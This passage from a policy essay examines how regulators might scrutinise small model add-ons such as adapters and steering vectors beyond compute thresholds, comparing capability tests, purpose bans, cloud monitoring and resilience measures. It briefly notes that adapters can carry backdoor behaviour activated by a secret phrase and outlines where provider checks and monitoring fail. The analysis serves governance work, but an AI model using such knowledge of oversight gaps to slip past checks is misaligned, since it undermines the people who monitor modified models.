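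**Providers that run customers' adapters** have the base model, the add-on and the means to run both. Before accepting an adapter, they can compare the model's outputs with and without it on a standard set of prompts. They can also withdraw it later from everyone who uses it through their service. But they may not check, and two such companies offered thousands of the harmful image models that Wang and colleagues counted in *Monet*. Tests before use also miss behaviour that only a secret phrase activates, unless other outputs show signs of it. Monitoring customers' requests could catch more, but the provider would have to read private conversations or analyse them automatically.

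### Which add-ons tracking could reach

Tracking is most likely to work on adapters that people share publicly or run through a company, particularly if the adapters have a narrow purpose and their makers don't disguise them. Many adapters for making images of real people fit this description, because their makers want strangers to find them. A provider can also inspect soft prompts and steering vectors that customers upload, although most tests with measured results have been on adapters or full fine-tuning.

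Tracking can't reach a file that someone makes and uses on their own computer, or a file of a few bytes that they paste into a private message. It would also often miss an adapter trained on mixed data, or one merged into a model that someone then trains further. If an add-on improves a general skill, an overseer may see the file, the data and the customer's name and still have no reason to think it dangerous. Tracking might help investigators after a rare but very serious misuse, but it would be a weak way to prevent one, because a determined person needs only one working file.

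## Should something other than compute trigger scrutiny?

Lawmakers could detect some of the add-ons a compute threshold misses by using other triggers, such as a test of how much a model's behaviour has changed or a ban on tools made for a harmful purpose. None of these would detect a file that someone makes and uses in private. Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is meant to identify base models that deserve a closer look, so it doesn't need to detect add-ons.

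### A first filter

Heim and Koessler point out that regulators in other fields also start with an easily measured number. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies the risk more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only fairly cheap duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and that any further duties should depend on the test results. They argue that developers should be able to drop any precautions they take in the meantime if these prove unnecessary. They also think that most AI rules, including liability and criminal law, shouldn't depend on compute at all.

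If a compute threshold works as a filter, it may not need to catch every adapter. It selects the base model for scrutiny, and the developer's own fine-tuning tests cover much of what an outsider's adapter could unlock. Heim and Koessler propose that developers repeat these tests periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family, but not for every minor variant. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise calls thresholds one of the best current options for triggering further scrutiny.

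This defence assumes that enhancements can improve a model only to a limited extent. Heim and Koessler expect enhancements to keep improving, but not to let a model match those pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They add that some enhancements work better on larger models, which would help the largest models keep their lead. They suggest that a regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower than it otherwise would, to be safe.

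The smallest adapters fit this expectation so far. Training 120 numbers improved Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics about as much as doubling its training compute would have, but matching a model at the European threshold would take a gain equivalent to about a twelvefold increase. Even a tenfold buffer, which would lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, wouldn't bring Qwen2.5-7B under scrutiny, because its training took 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

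Heim and Koessler also give reasons both to lower and to raise a threshold over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because more small developers can afford to cross any fixed line. For machine-learning chips, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism overlooks the thresholds' limited role as a filter, but they agree that regulators will have to keep updating them.

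An adapter would probably also have escaped the lower threshold that the revoked US executive order set for one dangerous field, biology. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes and proteins. That is about 4,500 times the compute of the 26-byte update, and a language model with a biological adapter has still been trained mostly on ordinary text. Heim and Koessler are unsure that the threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools typically need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of the data.

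### Gains that training compute doesn't record

Critics of model-by-model rules say a growing share of capability comes from what people do with a model after its developer finishes training it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and divide them into three types.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, for example by reasoning for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite work in which a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, using a technique called recursive self-aggregation, performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

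AI systems gain capability from tools, elaborate prompts, teams of cooperating agents and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of this kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Once someone knows how to build such a system, the method can spread freely.

Asset gain comes from resources that the model's developer and testers don't have, such as classified data on pathogens, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that a specialised dataset can be worth as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. A gain that large would make Qwen2.5-7B equivalent to a model trained with 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above every legal threshold, but only on the task the data was for. Heim and Koessler cite the same source, a 2023 paper by Davidson and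 colleagues, for a much lower range of 5 to 20 times, so both sides can draw on it, depending on which enhancement they mean.

Most adapters belong under systems gain, where Goemans and colleagues put narrow fine-tuning. Soft prompts and steering vectors fit there too, since they customise a finished model in much the same way. But an add-on can also carry the other two gains. If it makes a model write longer chains of reasoning, part of the improvement comes from the extra computation during use. If a laboratory trains an adapter on unpublished results, the adapter contains an asset. Goemans and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that only a few organisations hold restricted assets, but this is less reassuring once the asset is in a file of a few megabytes that an employee could copy.

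Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still sets the limit. Most of the famous demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so testing those models remains the most useful single measure. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the best models stay ahead. This also answers Heim and Koessler's point about skipping generations, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job, even if a better one exists.

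Nine of the eleven researchers behind the paper work at Google DeepMind, which would share its responsibilities with other companies under some of their proposals. However, they conclude that the testing of base models needs additions, and they don't propose to drop it.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

In the United States, the argument has mostly been about where to put the line. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, outlines a federal law that would apply only to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,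 compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests.

OpenAI had published a rival framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for giving far more detail on preemption (overriding state laws) than on how to define thresholds or measure anything against them.

By October, a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Politico obtained the confidential text, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), and critics on opposing sides objected to it. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*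 (Gold, 2026) describes a company with a reputation for promoting safety that suddenly had to defend itself.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the bill covered too much. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a federal law built on five principles, including risk assessment, outside auditing and limits on the speed of AI development. Sacks responded on November 30 that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Smaller firms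 would therefore have to pay for rules meant for the most advanced systems, and rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, a federal threshold of 10²⁶, the figure in the state laws, would not cover most of one leading developer's new models. McCandlish and Sacks could both be right if the 10²⁷ figure describes the very largest training runs and most commercial models are smaller. But McCandlish's statement weakens the inference that a model trained with far less than 10²⁷ FLOP must be far less capable than frontier models.

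Sacks's objection about cost has much less force against any bill that keeps the June framework's financial test. His word "eventually" fits a rule based on compute alone. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in chip time, and at the rate of improvement they cite, that would fall below $2 million in a little under four years. But cheaper chips wouldn't give a start-up $500 million in revenue. Under the June framework, a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but earned $50 million a year and spent $100 million on research would have no duties.

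None of this would change much for an outsider who makes an add-on. The 26-byte update is far below any of these thresholds, and its maker would not meet the financial test either. A lower threshold could still help indirectly by requiring more developers to test their base models.

The framework does have a capability trigger, but only for companies it already covers. They would have to publish a new system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) before widely releasing a covered model that was materially more capable in a dangerous field than their earlier ones, or had materially weaker safeguards. If Anthropic improved its own model with a tiny adapter, this duty would depend on what the adapter did, not its size.

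### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could apply the same idea to outsiders by asking how much a model's behaviour changes after someone modifies it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two direct tests of this and a set of proxies that take fewer resources to measure. The study is advice from outside experts, and the Commission's own guidelines use the one-third compute criterion instead.

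The direct test they prefer compares capability profiles. Testers score the original and the altered model in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C₁ is the original model's level in the first domain and C₁′ is the altered model's. If successive modifications keep moving each capability in the same direction, their distances add up to the total distance from the original model. A regulator could therefore track the combined effect of a chain of small adapters made by different people, which the compute criterion handles poorly.

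The other direct test compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If observed agreement is 0.9 and expected agreement is 0.6, κ is 0.75. A κ of 1 means the models always make the same choice with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

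Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because breadth defines a general-purpose model. They acknowledge that a profile would not flag a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks. This is a serious gap for add-ons, since most of those with measured gains improve a narrow range of tasks. Comparing individual answers can reveal narrow changes, but only if the regulator has chosen questions in the right field. A chemistry adapter could go undetected if the questions were all about history.

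Both tests also measure how much an adapter changes a model, whether or not the change makes the model more dangerous. Suppose one adapter raises a model by a full level in a single domain, and another, badly made, lowers it by half a level in all four. The first has a distance of 1 and the second a distance of 2, so the adapter that only damages the model counts as the bigger change. This would happen often, because removing skills is much easier than adding them, as Pacchiardi and colleagues stress. A regulator worried about misuse could count only gains in fields such as biology and hacking.

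The proxies are meant to save the trouble of testing. They include the money and compute spent on a modification, the amount and variety of its training data, and the number of parameters it changed. The 26-byte update took about $16 of chip time and 7,500 maths problems to train 13 numbers, so it would score close to zero on nearly all of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose checking the proxies experimentally before regulators use them. Researchers would vary each quantity for one training method, apply the method to several models, and see whether the quantity predicts the change in the capability profile. A regulator would set a limit on a proxy only after that.

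Each method would need its own experiments, because training 13 numbers improved the model much more with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest focusing on the few methods most people use, including both kinds of training with LoRA.

They classify LoRA, soft prompts, prefixes and BitFit as fine-tuning, but treat steering as a way of running the model that leaves it unaltered. BitFit trains only a model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), and a fixed steering vector can do exactly the same arithmetic as a bias term. Oddly, then, under their account the same vector would modify the model if it were saved in the model's files, but not if software added it during use.

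Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to say how large a change makes a model new. They regard this as a policy choice, and say it would require data they don't have on how many altered models each possible limit would catch. They expect direct testing to be "moderately burdensome". Whoever modified the model is the natural person to test it, but if a duty begins only once a test shows a large change, nobody has a reason to run the test. A law would first have to require testing by a specific group, such as companies that sell modified models. Requiring it from everyone who posts an adapter would burden hobbyists and students, including the many whose adapters only change a style.

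### Rules for companies

Lawmakers can regulate the company instead of the model, so that they don't have to decide when a model counts as new. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance. It includes safety committees, channels for reporting problems and named people who answer for decisions. Stricter versions would require a company to register or get permission to operate. The main advantage is that a company can review everything it does with a model together. An adapter, a set of tools and longer reasoning time might each look harmless but together make a system dangerous, and a rule applied to one model at a time could miss this.

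The American state laws and Anthropic's proposal already combine compute with a financial test. Anthropic's proposal would go further by requiring covered companies to include every model they offer to outsiders in their six-monthly risk reports. This requirement could cover adapters that the companies make, and lawmakers could extend it to adapters that they train for customers. Large firms would bear most of the cost.

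Goemans and colleagues accept that such rules do not work well for open-weight models or for development spread over many people, which is how most shared add-ons are made. They also warn that licences can protect established companies from competition and that internal safety procedures can turn into paperwork.

Companies that host or run other people's add-ons may be a better target for scrutiny than developers. But the size tests that lawmakers use for platforms would miss Civitai, an important host. Even at 12 to 13 million visitors a month, it was far below the 45 million monthly users in the EU at which the Digital Services Act's extra duties begin. A rule for hosts would need a criterion closer to the risk, such as whether a company lets strangers distribute adapters or run them on its servers.

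### Banning tools by purpose

A ban on tools with a particular purpose can be applied without measuring compute, size or capability. The UK offence on AI tools for child abuse images applies to people who possess, make or distribute tools designed for that purpose. An adapter could be covered however small it was and however little compute its training used. The EU ban on nudification apps also depends on what a tool is for. Heim and Koessler's position is compatible with both, since they want criminal law to apply regardless of compute.

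Such bans suit image add-ons, because the maker usually has to advertise what a file does before strangers will want it. Almost all of the burden falls on people who make or spread harmful tools and on the sites that have to remove them. Someone who trains an adapter to imitate ink painting has nothing to report. Researchers who test models for these abilities need a legal exception, because a thorough test may involve making what the law forbids.

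Bans based on an add-on's purpose are hard to enforce because purpose is hard to prove. Uploaders can conceal it by choosing an uninformative name, as some did after Civitai banned models of real people. Image-editing models can undress a person in a photograph without any adapter, and their makers can point to many innocent uses. Purpose is even harder to prove for language models. An adapter that makes a model better at chemistry or at finding software flaws is useful to students and security firms, and the file doesn't show what its next user intends. A ban broad enough to cover such an adapter would also cover legitimate research, while a narrow one would apply only when investigators had other evidence that someone planned to misuse it.

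### Checks at the point of use

Goemans and colleagues also look at products built on AI models. Under their proposal, a company that builds a product on someone else's model, such as a coding assistant, would have to test it and reduce its risks if it were much more capable than the base model. This would cover any adapter inside the product without a legal ruling on the adapter itself. Most products don't extend what AI can do, and Goemans and colleagues would leave those to existing law. They admit that the few that do would be hard to find among so many. The rule also wouldn't cover a person who posts an adapter for free, because they have no product.

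Proposed measures for AI agents include unique identifiers, limits on what an agent may access, and common rules for how agents communicate. These work the same way whether an agent's skill comes from its base model or from an adapter. For example, an online bank could refuse any agent without an identifier. But these measures can't affect a model that only gives advice to the person running it.

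Cloud companies could check who their customers are, look for signs of misuse in their activity, and watch for unusual amounts of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these checks are most promising when combined. If an automatic filter flagged possible work on a pathogen and the same customer's use of computation suddenly rose, the company might have grounds to inspect selected records. They doubt that monitoring on this scale would be legal or commercially realistic, and note that one critic considers customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. A cloud company would probably not notice the add-on itself, because training one can look like any other small job and an adapter merged into the model takes no extra computation to run. But the company might notice what someone did with it, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws.

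The last proposal, societal resilience, doesn't require detecting anything about the AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and the US government's AI Action Plan requires researchers with federal funding to use suppliers that do this well. Screening works equally well whether the customer learned what to order from a large model, a small model with an adapter or a textbook. Anthropic devotes half of its framework to such measures and wants attacks to be harder "wherever the capability originates". Resilience is the best fit for untraceable add-ons, but it needs a physical or technical step where somebody can intervene, so it does much less for a person whose photograph has already been turned into a sexual image.

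### Combining triggers

| Trigger or measure | Add-ons it would notice | Who has the duty | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None of ordinary size | Developers of large base models | Leaves small base models untested |
| Measured change in behaviour | Those that someone tests for the right skill | People or companies that modify models | Repeated testing, with no agreed limit |
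| Company size or spending | Those that a covered company makes or runs | Large developers, and hosts if the law names them | Misses individuals and may favour large firms |
| Harmful purpose | Those whose purpose is evident | Makers, owners and distributors | Can't separate good and bad uses of a general skill |
| Capability of a finished product | Those inside a much-improved product | The company that sells the product | Hard to find the few products that matter |
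| Agent rules | None, but they limit what an agent can do | Agent operators and online services | No effect on a model that only gives advice |
| Cloud monitoring | Rarely the file, sometimes its misuse | Cloud companies | Loss of privacy, and no view of home computers |
| Societal resilience | None, but it works without finding them | Governments and suppliers such as DNA makers | Years of public investment |

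Combining triggers has different effects depending on whether a law joins them with "and" or "or". Anthropic's framework uses "and", so it covers only developers that meet both the compute test and the financial test. This spares small firms, but adding a test this way can only shorten the list of covered developers. To reach add-ons, a law needs at least one other trigger that applies on its own, such as a harmful purpose or a measured gain in a dangerous field.

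Joining every trigger with "or" would create too many false alarms. Suppose a hosting site receives 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are dangerous, and has two independent tests. Each test flags 90 percent of the dangerous adapters and 5 percent of the harmless ones. If the site investigates every adapter that either test flags, it finds 99 of the dangerous ones but also examines about 9,700 harmless ones. If it investigates only those that both tests flag, it finds 81 and examines about 250 harmless ones. Real tests tend to make some of the same mistakes, so requiring both would remove fewer false alarms than this. The site can also save money by running the cheaper test on everything and the expensive one only on the roughly 5,100 adapters that the first test flags. The same reasoning supports using compute as a first filter.

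Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. A similar combination could work for add-ons. Compute would still determine which base models developers must test, including with fine-tuning. Companies that sell modified models or run other people's adapters would do a quick comparison before offering them, and a full test only if the comparison showed a gain in a listed dangerous field. Purpose bans would apply to everyone, but hobbyists would have no paperwork unless they made something the law forbids.

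Critics could say that such a patchwork spreads regulators too thin and several of its parts are not ready. Goemans and colleagues concede that some of their proposals could not work immediately, but argue for preparing them before base-model testing visibly fails. The argument for preparing early is strongest for resilience. Anthropic notes that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build, so governments can't wait until a trigger is met to start.
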